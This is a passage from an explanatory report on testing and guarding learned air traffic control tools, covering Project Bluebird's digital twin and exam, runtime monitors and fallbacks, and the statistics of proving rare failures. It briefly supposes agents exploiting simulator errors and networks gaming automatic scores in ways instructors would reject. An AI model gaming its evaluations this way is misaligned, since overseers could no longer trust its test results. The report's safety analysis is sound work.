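The evidence for the twin's version of real airspace is more mixed. The twin combines a standard physics model of aircraft performance with corrections learned from radar records. Pepper and colleagues tested its predictions on Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model alone. That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height. The test may also overstate the twin's accuracy. Keane and colleagues give July to September 2019 as the period of the training data, so some of the test flights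 may have been in that data.

For examining agents, the twin needs to produce a realistic variety of flights, so that an agent cannot rely on every 737 descending in the same way. It does not need to predict each flight exactly. Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real 737s took to reach the bottom of their descent. On average, the simulated times would have to shift by about 32 seconds to match the real ones. The project has not decided how small this difference must be. Keane and colleagues judge the match partly by whether the simulated and real flights look alike on a graph.

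Keane and colleagues want to replace such informal judgements with an assurance case, a structured argument that links an overall claim to the evidence for it. The overall claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Eleven narrower claims support it, covering the source data, the simulated environment, the flight predictions and the connection to the agents. Each needs its own evidence, often broken down by aircraft type and manoeuvre, so that poor results for descending jets are visible even when results for cruising jets are good.

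The framework is useful mainly as a list of what is still missing. Keane and colleagues say that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Their argument covers accuracy and realism, not safety, and they assume that the twin and the agents can be assured separately. They acknowledge that the two might behave unexpectedly together. For instance, an agent could learn to exploit an error in the twin's descent rates that had never mattered to a human user.

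### The live shadow trial

The project also planned a shadow trial outside the training college, in which an agent would receive live traffic data but its decisions would not reach any aircraft. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the trial would take place in 2026. The agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty at NATS's centre in Swanwick.

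In an earlier trial using recorded traffic, one agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the traffic above it and commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta give no figures.

In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the live trial as an aim. They had recently gained access to live data but were still developing the twin's ability to use it. The project was due to end in 2026, but by early December it does not seem to have announced that the trial had taken place or published any results. NATS's website describes the project's aims but mentions no result. However, in autumn 2025, NATS used a platform that grew out of the project to assess trainee controllers (NATS, 2026).

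Even a successful shadow trial would give only limited evidence of what would have happened if controllers had followed the agent's advice. If the controller turns a jet left when the agent would have turned it right, the agent is from then on controlling a simulated jet, and the rest of the test depends on the twin's accuracy. Aircraft outside the agent's sector would also follow the live data, so controllers in the next sector would not react to what the agent did. A shadow trial would still be good at showing whether an agent can cope with late, missing or noisy data, and how often it disagrees with controllers.

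### Whether a pass would predict later performance

Ninety minutes in an invented sector is a tiny part of a controller's career, but the exam can still be informative about people because instructors know how people learn and go wrong. A trainee who can separate crossing traffic at 30,000 feet can almost certainly do it at 31,000. Trainees' mistakes also tend to have familiar causes, such as concentrating on one conflict and forgetting another, and often come with warning signs. A trainee who is close to being overloaded may hesitate or fall behind with radio calls before anything goes wrong. NATS also doesn't rely on the exam alone, since those who pass have more than two years of training ahead of them. Carvell and colleagues give no figures for how well the exam predicts even human trainees' later work.

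Examiners cannot assume the same of a neural network. Aziz and Wei's largest network, whose near-collisions rose sharply in heavy traffic, could have looked faultless in an exam with five aircraft. An instructor might not have noticed the small position errors that made Zongo and Wei's drone network far less safe. A network also issues bad instructions just as it issues good ones, without any hesitation that could warn the examiner.

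A network can also practise much faster than a trainee. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so a network could complete around 100 half-hour exercises in an hour. After thousands of repetitions, it might do well because it has adapted to the details of Medway and its simulated aircraft. Hiding the exam exercises prevents a network from memorising them, but not from adapting in this way, because the practice exercises take place in the same sector.

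The exam is easier to interpret for the kinds of agent that have taken it so far. If an instructor criticises one of Hawk's decisions, its developers can find the rule responsible and work out where else that rule applies. Falcon can display the plan it intends to follow, and an instructor can judge whether the plan makes sense. The project's reinforcement-learning agent picks its next instruction from the current positions and has no plan beyond that instruction to display, so an instructor would have to guess at its planning from what it did.

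Pepper and colleagues say that an agent that passed would still need substantial further validation and regulatory work before it could control live traffic, and that their aim for now is to assess how mature the technology is. Keane and colleagues propose much broader testing. An agent would take all 12 versions of the exam that NATS can give to trainees, then control traffic in each real sector on a range of dates, with different traffic patterns and in storms. It would have to maintain separation every time and match experienced controllers on other measures. For use in operations, they would add a deliberate search for failures, tests at the limits of what the agent can handle, and measures that focus on the worst results instead of the average.

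This is a good reply to the objection that three exercises are too few, and software can take an exam far more often than a person can. But instructors cannot watch thousands of hours of simulated traffic, so most of the scoring would have to be automatic. The project plans to refine automatic measures until their scores agree with those given by instructors. Developers would then probably train networks to score well on these measures, and a network might do so in ways an instructor would reject. Instructors would need to keep checking samples of its work, and the samples could still miss rare failures.

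For a learned tool, failing the exam is more informative than passing it. Three exercises exposed faults in Hawk and Falcon that a count of separation losses would have missed, and they would probably do the same for many networks. A pass would justify further testing, but it could not show that a network's dangerous errors are rare enough. Showing that would take far more traffic than any instructor could watch.

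The exam also tests a different job from the one a learned tool would probably do first. Marc Thomas, who leads work on the twin at NATS, told Karp and Iannotta that an agent could support controllers' decisions in the medium term. In the exam, an agent carries out its own plan for the whole sector. When a tool only advises, its plan may depend on three instructions, and the controller may give the first, change the second and be too busy to give the third. Machine Basic Training does not test whether the aircraft would still be safe in that case.

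## The view that a guarded tool need not be fully trusted

Engineers who work on runtime assurance accept that a learned tool will sometimes be wrong, and try to stop its mistakes from doing harm. They add a runtime monitor, which is a separate program that checks the tool during use and can block or replace its answers. They also add a simple fallback that the monitor can switch to. Developers can verify both by conventional methods, so the safety argument depends much more on them than on the learned tool. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the avionics company Collins Aerospace accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but expects the architecture around it to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

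Control engineers proposed this idea in 1998 as the "simplex architecture", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. It is useful only if checking an answer is easier than finding one, which is often true of conflict resolution. A tool may have to search many combinations of turns and climbs for a dozen aircraft, whereas a monitor only has to project the chosen plan forward and measure the distances between aircraft.

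### Tool, monitor, switch and fallback

The standards organisation ASTM International publishes a standard for this approach, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers any component that its developers did not build by accepted aviation methods. Applied to an invented tool that recommends turns, it would work like this:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data. It drops impossible values and compares related measurements, such as a jet's reported speed and the distance it has moved since the last update.
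2. The learned tool recommends turning a jet 20 degrees left.
3. The monitor projects the turn forward and finds that the jet would pass 6 miles from another aircraft. Separation is 5 miles, but the designers set the monitor to act at 7.
4. A switch discards the turn and passes on the fallback's answer instead. The fallback might be a short program that looks for an unoccupied altitude.
5. The monitor keeps watching, and can return control to the learned tool once the traffic is safely spaced again.

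The gap between 7 miles and 5 gives the fallback time to act. If the aircraft come closer than 5 miles, the whole system has failed.

The designers must also work out where the monitor can detect bad behaviour and where the fallback can restore safety, and they may use the tool only where both are possible. This could be a severe limit, because controllers could not use the example tool at the busiest times if heavy traffic left no unoccupied altitudes.

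Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, say the protective parts need the same assurance level that the learned tool would otherwise have needed. A monitor written as ordinary code could meet the strict assurance levels that EASA does not allow for learned components, but under EASA's current guidance the monitor would have to be a separate part of the system. Developers could also retrain the network without repeating as much of the approval process, which was one of the aims of the revision.

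ASTM wrote the standard for drones and says only that it "may be applicable" to ground systems. The standard's first example, in which the pilot is the unverified component, is a system in service on F-16 fighters that takes over and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16. Their system mixes the pilot's commands with those of a fallback manoeuvre and gives the fallback more weight as the jet approaches a limit. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system kept the jet within them every time.

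This is good evidence that runtime assurance can work, but the F-16 had two advantages over air traffic control. Its computer could move the controls directly, and its limits were fixed. A ground-based tool has to act through a controller, a radio call and a pilot. Turning a jet away from one aircraft can also send it towards another, so air traffic control has no manoeuvre that is nearly always safe, as pulling up is for the F-16.

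ASTM allows a person to act as the fallback, so the simplest guard for an advisory tool would hide bad recommendations and leave the decision to the controller. This is safe only if the controller can take over in time. The guard also does not help when the tool misses a conflict and recommends nothing. To detect missed conflicts, it has to check the traffic as well as the tool's output, which requires running a conventional conflict detector alongside the tool.

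### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors look for signs that the tool is out of its depth, instead of checking what its advice would do. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide them into three kinds:

- **Operational design domain monitors** check written rules, such as whether the wind and traffic density are within the ranges the developers specified.
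- **Out-of-distribution monitors** compare each input with the training data and reject those that look too different.
- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** examine the network's internal values or its answers for patterns associated with mistakes.

The last kind exists because an input's unfamiliarity only roughly predicts whether a network will get it wrong. A network can handle an input unlike any in its training data correctly and still make errors on inputs that look ordinary.

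Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. In the first step, before any monitoring began, they found that about 36% of the 12,212 training images fell outside the conditions the network was meant for. Their out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images, the four together can reject up to 4%.

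Dangerous cases are much rarer than 4%, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 4% of good recommendations will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a conflict-resolution tool makes 20 recommendations an hour and gives hazardous advice once in 10,000 hours. The monitor would raise about 8,000 false alarms for every piece of hazardous advice. Dario and colleagues therefore measure monitors by the safe cases they reject as well as by the dangerous ones they catch and miss.

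Developers can set a limit on a monitor's miss rate in advance if they have enough examples of failure. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots when a manoeuvre is becoming unsafe. It compares the latest measurements with recordings of earlier unsafe runs and alerts the pilot if they are similar enough. The researchers built it from ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 more runs. The measured miss rate stayed below the limit they chose.

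The number of recorded failures restricts how low that limit can go. With 50 recorded failures, there is up to a 1 in 51 chance that the next one will be less recognisable than all of them, so this kind of method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 requires at least 99 recorded failures. The guarantee also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a tool whose failures are hard to foresee.

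### Acting while the fallback still works

An alert that comes too late is as bad as no alert. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* counts a miss if the monitor has not warned the pilot by a set time before the failure. ASTM requires designers to add up every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Singletary and colleagues turn this into a precise test. At each moment, their system simulates what would happen if the fallback started immediately. The jet's current state counts as safe only if the fallback would keep the jet within its limits throughout and end in a condition the jet can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. For two aircraft, the safety margin is the smallest distance between them during the simulated fallback, minus the required separation. The monitor must act before that margin reaches zero, even if the aircraft are still far apart.

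If two jets are flying straight at each other at the same altitude and closing at 16 miles a minute, the fallback is for one of them to descend 1,000 feet, which takes 30 seconds. The controller and pilot together need about 20 seconds to respond. If the monitor takes another 10 to confirm the problem with fresh data, the recovery takes 60 seconds, during which the jets close 16 miles. The monitor must act before they are 21 miles apart, so that 5 miles remain when the descent is complete.

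If the monitor acts when the jets are 17 miles apart, they reach the 5-mile limit 45 seconds later. By then the descent has lasted only 15 seconds, and the jets are 500 feet apart vertically. Since the 20-second delay is an average, a careful designer would make the monitor act well before the jets are 21 miles apart, to allow for longer delays.

Acting earlier means relying on a longer prediction, which is less certain. The plans for ARGOS, EUROCONTROL's prototype for automating some of a controller's work, allow for this by requiring more space between aircraft in longer predictions. According to Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, the minimum is 5 miles now, 6 miles in predictions one minute ahead, and 8 miles in predictions eight minutes ahead.

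A monitor with these margins would flag two jets on course to pass 7 miles apart if it checked them eight minutes ahead, but not one minute ahead. If passing distances were evenly spread and the predictions exactly right, one in six of the pairs flagged at one minute would never have lost separation, compared with three in eight at eight minutes. In practice, the share of false alarms at eight minutes would be higher, because the controller often already plans to turn one of the aircraft.

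ASTM tells designers to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not suggest a figure. For a tool that separates aircraft, the timing condition sets the latest moment to act, and the false-alarm rate at that moment may be higher than controllers will tolerate.

### When the monitor misses the same cases

Suppose a tool gives hazardous advice once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 hazardous case in 100. If the misses are unrelated to what made the tool go wrong, hazardous advice gets through once in a million hours (10,000 × 100).

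But if the tool and the monitor tend to fail together, the calculation should use the share of this particular tool's mistakes that the monitor misses, rather than the monitor's average miss rate. If the monitor misses half of them, hazardous advice gets through once in 20,000 hours, fifty times as often as the average rate implies.

Even a small overlap in failures makes the monitor much less effective. Suppose 2% of the hazardous advice comes from a cause that always defeats the monitor too, such as a wrong wind forecast that both programs use. If the monitor misses 1% of the rest, it misses 2.98% overall, and hazardous advice gets through about once in 336,000 hours. Catching all the rest would only improve this to once in 500,000 hours.

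There seems to be no published measurement of how often a monitor and a learned air traffic tool fail on the same cases. The tool's real failures are rare, so developers mostly have to test monitors on failures they create themselves. Dario and colleagues, for instance, made test images by adding fog, blur, noise and other defects. A monitor may catch such defects and still miss whatever causes the tool's mistakes in service.

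The most relevant experiment is probably Zongo and Wei's, on the drone network that became much less safe when its position data were wrong. They tried two guards, both of which first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data. The first guard overrode the network's speed selection if a safety formula predicted that the drones would get too close too quickly. The second gave the network the most dangerous situation as input, without overriding its output.

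The first guard produced no measurable improvement. At its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every decision when the data were accurate or nearly accurate, yet the drones still came within 100 metres of each other about as often as they did without it. Zongo and Wei think this happened because the formula looked only one second ahead, while the network had learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds.

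The second guard worked far better, cutting the average number of times drones came within 100 metres from 0.24 per run to 0.02 across all the levels of error tested. With accurate data, however, the number rose from 0.02 to 0.08, perhaps because the network was reacting to dangers that did not exist. With only 100 runs at each level, some of that rise could be due to chance.

Both guards used the same faulty positions as the network, so neither was independent of it. The second succeeded because Zongo and Wei gave it a rough upper limit on the errors. When they set that limit to 6 metres, the guard gave little protection against errors of 15 metres or more. They also assumed that the drones' headings were always correct, and acknowledge that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the guard.

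A monitor that uses a separate source of data and a different method should share fewer failures with the tool. ASTM's standard permits this but does not require it. Different data would not help if the designers of both programs overlooked the same thing, for example if neither program had data showing that a block of airspace had closed. NATS's backup system failed in 2023 because it shared the main system's flaw.

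### Agent Mallard

Project Bluebird's Agent Mallard is meant for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side. It has a check built into its decision-making. Every few seconds, it simulates the next hour of traffic in the project's digital twin. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilots, and also tests what would happen if a radio failure left aircraft without instructions for 15 minutes.

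If the simulation shows a conflict, Mallard works through a ranked list of standard solutions. For two jets approaching head-on, the first choice is to move them into side lanes 7 miles apart. This keeps them at least 5 miles apart as long as each stays within a mile of its lane. The navigation standard requires that accuracy for only 95% of the flight time, so Kent and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say the separation is guaranteed.

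Mallard then simulates the whole sector again to check whether the solution has caused a new conflict. It can add up to three solutions in a row before it has to go back and try another option. With five options for each conflict, a full search could take 156 simulations of the sector, and many more when it repeats them with different winds and delays. Kent and colleagues have not yet reported whether Mallard can do this fast enough in busy traffic.

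If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests and describe the fallback as only an approximation of a reasonable recovery. The search is most likely to fail in dense traffic, when unoccupied altitudes are also hardest to find, so the search and the fallback could easily fail together.

Mallard's check also depends on the digital twin used to make its plans. Varying the wind and the pilots' delays protects against the kinds of error the designers included, but an error in the twin itself could make a dangerous plan look safe in every simulation. As of January 2026, Mallard had resolved conflicts in a few simple exercises, and a full evaluation was still to come.

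### ARGOS

EUROCONTROL is developing ARGOS for its Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says the system would show controllers the conflict-free options, propose the best ones and, in certain conditions, such as at night, carry them out by itself.

Hendrickx describes a plan to automate simple situations completely and gradually extend this to more situations, while controllers handle the complex ones with the computer's help. The centre chose this approach over automating a little more of every flight each year. ARGOS would send instructions by data link, then check them against what the aircraft reports back. For example, after sending a new altitude, it would compare that altitude with the one the crew had selected.

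Limiting ARGOS to simple traffic is a kind of guard, and it depends on recognising which flights are simple. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) found that Maastricht controllers differed in how they rated flights but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex. In simulations where a computer handled some flights and a controller the rest, de Rooij found that the computer needed to follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors as the controller, to reduce conflicts between its flights and the controller's. A simple flight can also become complex when another aircraft changes course, and the controller may then have to take over a flight they have not been following.

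ARGOS does not seem to have entered operation by early December 2026. The undated factsheet still describes it as a vision of the centre's next system. In a press release about plans for 2026 and beyond, EUROCONTROL quoted the centre's director, Peggy Devestel, on its "drive to explore new technologies, including automation".

### Keeping machine learning out of the decision

Neither Mallard nor ARGOS uses a learned component to decide what aircraft should do, which makes their decisions much easier to check. As with Hawk, developers can trace a bad decision by Mallard to a rule, and they can also see which alternatives it rejected. Rules can go through existing approval procedures, and Hendrickx says ARGOS will use the current certification process.

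This design narrows the range of solutions. Mallard can only use manoeuvres on its list, and it treats each conflict as a problem between two aircraft, so it may struggle when several converge at once. It would also have to hand over to controllers or another tool if storms forced aircraft off the fixed routes. A learned tool might do better in these situations, but nobody seems to have tested one against Mallard on the same traffic. It would be worth trying a learned tool that proposes plans together with a simulation like Mallard's that rejects the unsafe ones, provided the two did not learn from the same errors.

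Machine learning can still affect the decisions of a rules-based system through its predictions, as it does in Bluebird's digital twin. Hendrickx lists a learned model of climb rates and speeds among the more advanced requirements for ARGOS. If such a model overestimates a jet's climb rate, the jet may end up level with an aircraft it was supposed to be well above. This could happen even if every rule worked correctly, and a monitor that used the same model would approve the climb. To catch the error, the monitor would need another source for the climb rate, such as radar measurements of the climb so far.

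## The view that no feasible test justifies letting learned tools separate aircraft

A guard around a learned tool makes dangerous failures rarer, but somebody still has to show that they are rare enough. Sceptics think no practical amount of testing can show this for tools that separate aircraft minutes ahead, even if those tools are in fact safe enough.

The argument comes from research on ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for showing that complex software meets the strictest safety targets. Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure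 in a billion hours had prompted their 1993 paper. They accepted that testing can support more modest claims.

### How long a tool must run without failing

Suppose a tool fails at a constant average rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the test must be long enough that a tool failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

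e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p.

The table applies this rule to tools that run day and night at controllers' workstations, known as positions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | At one position | At 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
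| One in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A tool that meets the requirement could easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is a third of the permitted rate p, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3/p hours. One failure raises the required test length to about 4.7/p hours. To have a 95% chance of completing the original 3/p hours without a failure, the tool would need a true failure rate of about one-sixtieth of p.

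Airliner systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours because the aviation system is so large. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### What air traffic targets would require

EUROCONTROL's 2001 limit was about one accident in 65 million flight hours. Flight hours add up faster than hours at a controller's position, because an hour of testing in a sector with ten aircraft at a time counts as ten flight hours.

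If a conflict-resolution tool gets 1% of that limit, as in the earlier example, the testing time depends on how many of its wrong recommendations get past the other layers of protection and cause a collision.

| Wrong recommendations that end in a collision | Failure-free testing needed in 1,000 sectors |
|---|---|
| All of them | 220 years |
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 weeks |

The bottom row looks feasible, so the sceptics' conclusion does not follow from the safety target alone. It also depends on how much the other layers of protection reduce the risk, which itself needs evidence. By the same rule of three, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 wrong recommendations without a collision to show that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in a collision. Simulations with planted errors could provide some of this evidence if controllers behave in them as they do at work.

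Some targets measure availability rather than whether the output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini cite a key computer in the FAA's Advanced Automation System, which was allowed less than 3 seconds of downtime a year. They warn that long, infrequent outages are probably less dangerous than certain kinds of incorrect output. A learned tool could meet an availability target and still give bad advice.

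### Urgent recommendations are rare

A long record of good recommendations can contain very little evidence about how a tool performs in dangerous moments. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 is urgent, meaning the controller has no time to try anything else if it is wrong. A million logged recommendations then include only about 100 urgent ones.

Suppose a tool handled about a million cases without a mistake, and 100 of them were urgent. This record supports an overall failure rate below about 3 in a million. For urgent cases, it supports only a rate below about 3%, because a tool that got 3% of them wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. If ten of the urgent cases involved thunderstorms, the record cannot rule out a failure rate of 26% in urgent cases near storms.

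At 20 recommendations an hour, collecting a million at one position takes nearly six years. Showing that the tool fails in fewer than one in 1,000 urgent cases would require 30 million recommendations, or about 170 years at one position. Testers could reduce this to two months by using 1,000 positions, but showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take them 20 months.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they count each urgent case as a separate test. Twenty urgent recommendations during the same storm may all depend on the same wind forecast, so they provide less evidence than 20 recommendations on different days.

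Developers can create additional urgent cases in a simulator, but they have to know what urgent cases look like and show that the simulated ones are about as difficult as the real ones.

### Retraining undermines the earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the tool stays the same. If developers retrain it every year, even 1,000 positions would provide only about 8.8 million hours of evidence on each version. If no failures occurred in that time, the evidence would support a failure rate below about one in 3 million hours, a limit 34 times weaker than one in 100 million.

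Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with repairs to ordinary software, most of which are smaller changes than retraining a network. A repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. They argue that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Evidence from before the repair regains its value only as that confidence grows.

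Developers can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on old recordings. If each recommendation takes a tenth of a second, a computer can replay a million of them in about 28 hours and list every one that has changed. This check is valuable but weaker than a fresh test if the new version trained on the same recordings. As in a shadow trial, the recorded traffic also no longer shows what would happen next once the new version turns a jet that the old one left on course.

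Repeated testing and repair also become less productive over time, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a military-style command and control system, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, too seldom for testing to find them one at a time.

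### Limits calculated from the training data

In principle, developers could avoid some of this testing with a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how often a network will be wrong on new data, calculated from its results in training. But EASA considers the known bounds for neural networks too loose, and a simple bound shows why.

Suppose a network gets all of its n training examples right. If its true error rate were ε, it would have had at most an e^(−εn) chance of doing so. But training selects one network from an enormous number of possible ones, and some bad network might have got every example right by luck. If b bits are enough to store the weights, there are up to 2^b possible networks. Allowing for all of them gives, with 95% confidence:

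error rate ≤ (0.69b + 3)/n.

A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has b = 3.2 million. After a million perfect training examples, the formula limits its error rate to about 220%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 220 million examples.

Researchers have found much tighter bounds, partly because trained networks often contain less information than their size suggests. If developers could compress this network to 10,000 bits without changing its answers, and it answered a million examples correctly, its error rate would be limited to 0.7%. That limit might be useful for a planning tool, but it is far too high for one that separates aircraft.

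A separate test set gives a better limit. The network is already fixed before the test, so the limit doesn't have to allow for other possible networks. The 0.69b term disappears, leaving 3/n, the same rule as for failure-free hours. Both limits assume that future traffic resembles the data, so neither covers distribution shift.

### What controllers' organisations say

Controllers' organisations share some of these worries, but their published positions are less absolute than the researchers' argument. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a policy that learned tools should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (the controller), and that controllers should always be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working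 paper for IFATCA's annual conference, includes the full text of the policy.

This would rule out a tool that separates aircraft by itself, but not one that recommends a turn for the controller to accept or reject. The policy requires testing and validation before an AI system comes into use, which suggests IFATCA thinks they have some value. The paper calls reliability "still a major challenge", particularly when people must decide quickly, and recommends testing and strict regulation in response.

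IFATCA is also concerned about who takes the blame. Under its policy, a controller is not responsible if an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. But IFATCA expects that a controller who rejected the advice and then lost separation would almost certainly be held liable in practice. This could push controllers towards accepting advice they doubt. IFATCA therefore argues that controllers should be free not to use a tool until liability is settled.

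By April 2026, an IFATCA working group had become more doubtful about separation in particular. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) suggests that researchers' expectations of AI may be "too ambitious with regard to the core tasks" of controllers, which it lists as separation and efficiency. The group sees more potential in making better predictions from large amounts of data, such as weather and traffic flow, and in processing speech and images. It calls AI tools "powerful but fallible partners" that need continuous human oversight.

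None of this is general opposition to AI. In IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management*, a representative objects to the common belief that controllers oppose any change, noting that they face changes nearly every week.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the American controllers' union, does not seem to have published a position on whether learned tools could separate aircraft. Its best-known recent complaint is about SMART, a planning tool that makes recommendations about managing airspace and scheduling flights, according to the FAA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports NATCA's statement that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. This complaint is about controllers' part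 in the project, so it is not evidence that the union accepts or rejects the statistical argument.

### Counting confidence gained before the test

Failure-free testing does not distinguish a carefully built tool from a carelessly built one. Bayesian methods instead start with the assessors' confidence in the tool and update it as results arrive. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the confidence they can justify, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

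Suppose assessors are 90% sure before testing that the tool's failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit p. In the worst case, the rate of a good tool is exactly p/10 and the rate of a bad one is only just above p, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The odds that the tool is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each failure-free hour multiplies them by e^(0.9p), so the test must last:

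t = ln(19/9)/(0.9p), or about 0.83/p.

For a limit of one failure in 100 million hours, this reduces the test from 300 million hours to 83 million, which still takes over nine years at 1,000 positions. If the assessors start out only 50% sure, they need 327 million hours, slightly more than the ordinary rule requires. If they start out 95% sure, they need no test. The method therefore helps most when assessors already have strong reasons for confidence.

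Littlewood and Strigini doubt that assessors can usually justify confidence that a system meets an extremely strict target. They consider a development method whose n previous products all met such a target. If assessors start out knowing nothing about the method's success rate, the chance that the next product also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight previous successes, and confirming each one would take a very long record of operation. Learned tools for separating aircraft have no such record, so n is zero and the formula gives 50%.

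The 1993 argument covers all complex software, so one could object that it would also have kept conventional flight-control software out of airliners. Littlewood and Strigini do not avoid this consequence. They note that the airborne software standard of the time set no numerical reliability target because no available method could give enough confidence that software met one, and they consider the good practice it required instead insufficient. The difficulty remains. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

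Learned tools still warrant stricter treatment, because reviewers cannot trace requirements through a neural network as they can through ordinary code. Reviewers therefore have less reason for confidence before testing starts, and the test has to provide more of the evidence.

### Simulating rare failures

The one clear advantage of simulation is speed. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that their argument does not apply to systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. In their example, where the chance of failure over ten hours must be below one in a billion, a system with ten inputs a second would take over a million years to test, while a system with one input a day would take 1.3 years if each test lasted a tenth of a second.

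A conflict-resolution tool is closer to the slow end of that range. At 20 recommendations an hour, one failure in 100 million hours is one in 2 billion recommendations, so a test would need 6 billion recommendations without a failure. If each took a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could finish the test in a week. Simulating 300 million hours of traffic in whole sectors would take 1,000 computers about eight months at the speed of Project Bluebird's digital twin.

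Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Counting losses of separation is quick, but it would miss the kind of unsafe planning that made Hawk fail its exam.

Rare-event simulation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a collision rate. In one method, called splitting, researchers divide the path to a collision into stages, such as two aircraft coming within 15 miles of each other, then within 10. When some runs reach a stage, researchers start many new runs from those points. Suppose one encounter in 100 million ends in a collision, and the path to it has eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being passed. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 8,000 in all, researchers could ideally estimate the collision rate to within about 27%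 (one standard error). Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 billion runs for the same precision.

This works only if failures develop through the chosen stages. Littlewood and Strigini note that a small change in a program's input can cause an abrupt change in its output, and that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from steadily increasing stress. A network might give good advice until an aircraft reaches one particular angle, then reverse it. Runs in which aircraft only come closer together may never lead to that angle.

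Adaptive stress testing uses a program to search for failures by controlling disturbances such as wind and slow pilot responses. The program scores higher when it causes a failure with more likely disturbances. This gives developers plausible failures to study, but not a failure rate. If the search finds nothing, the tool may be safe or the search may be poor. Directed searches can still find faults far better than random tests, as Bak and Tran's backward search of the ACAS Xu prototype showed.

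Every simulated failure rate also depends on the simulator. Suppose a tool fails once in 100 million simulated hours, but one real hour in 100,000 involves something the simulator leaves out. If the tool fails in 1% of those hours, that adds one failure per 10 million hours, and the true rate is 11 times the simulated one. To support the simulated rate, researchers would need real traffic to find out how often reality departs from the simulator and how the tool behaves when it does.

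### Pooling experience from many centres

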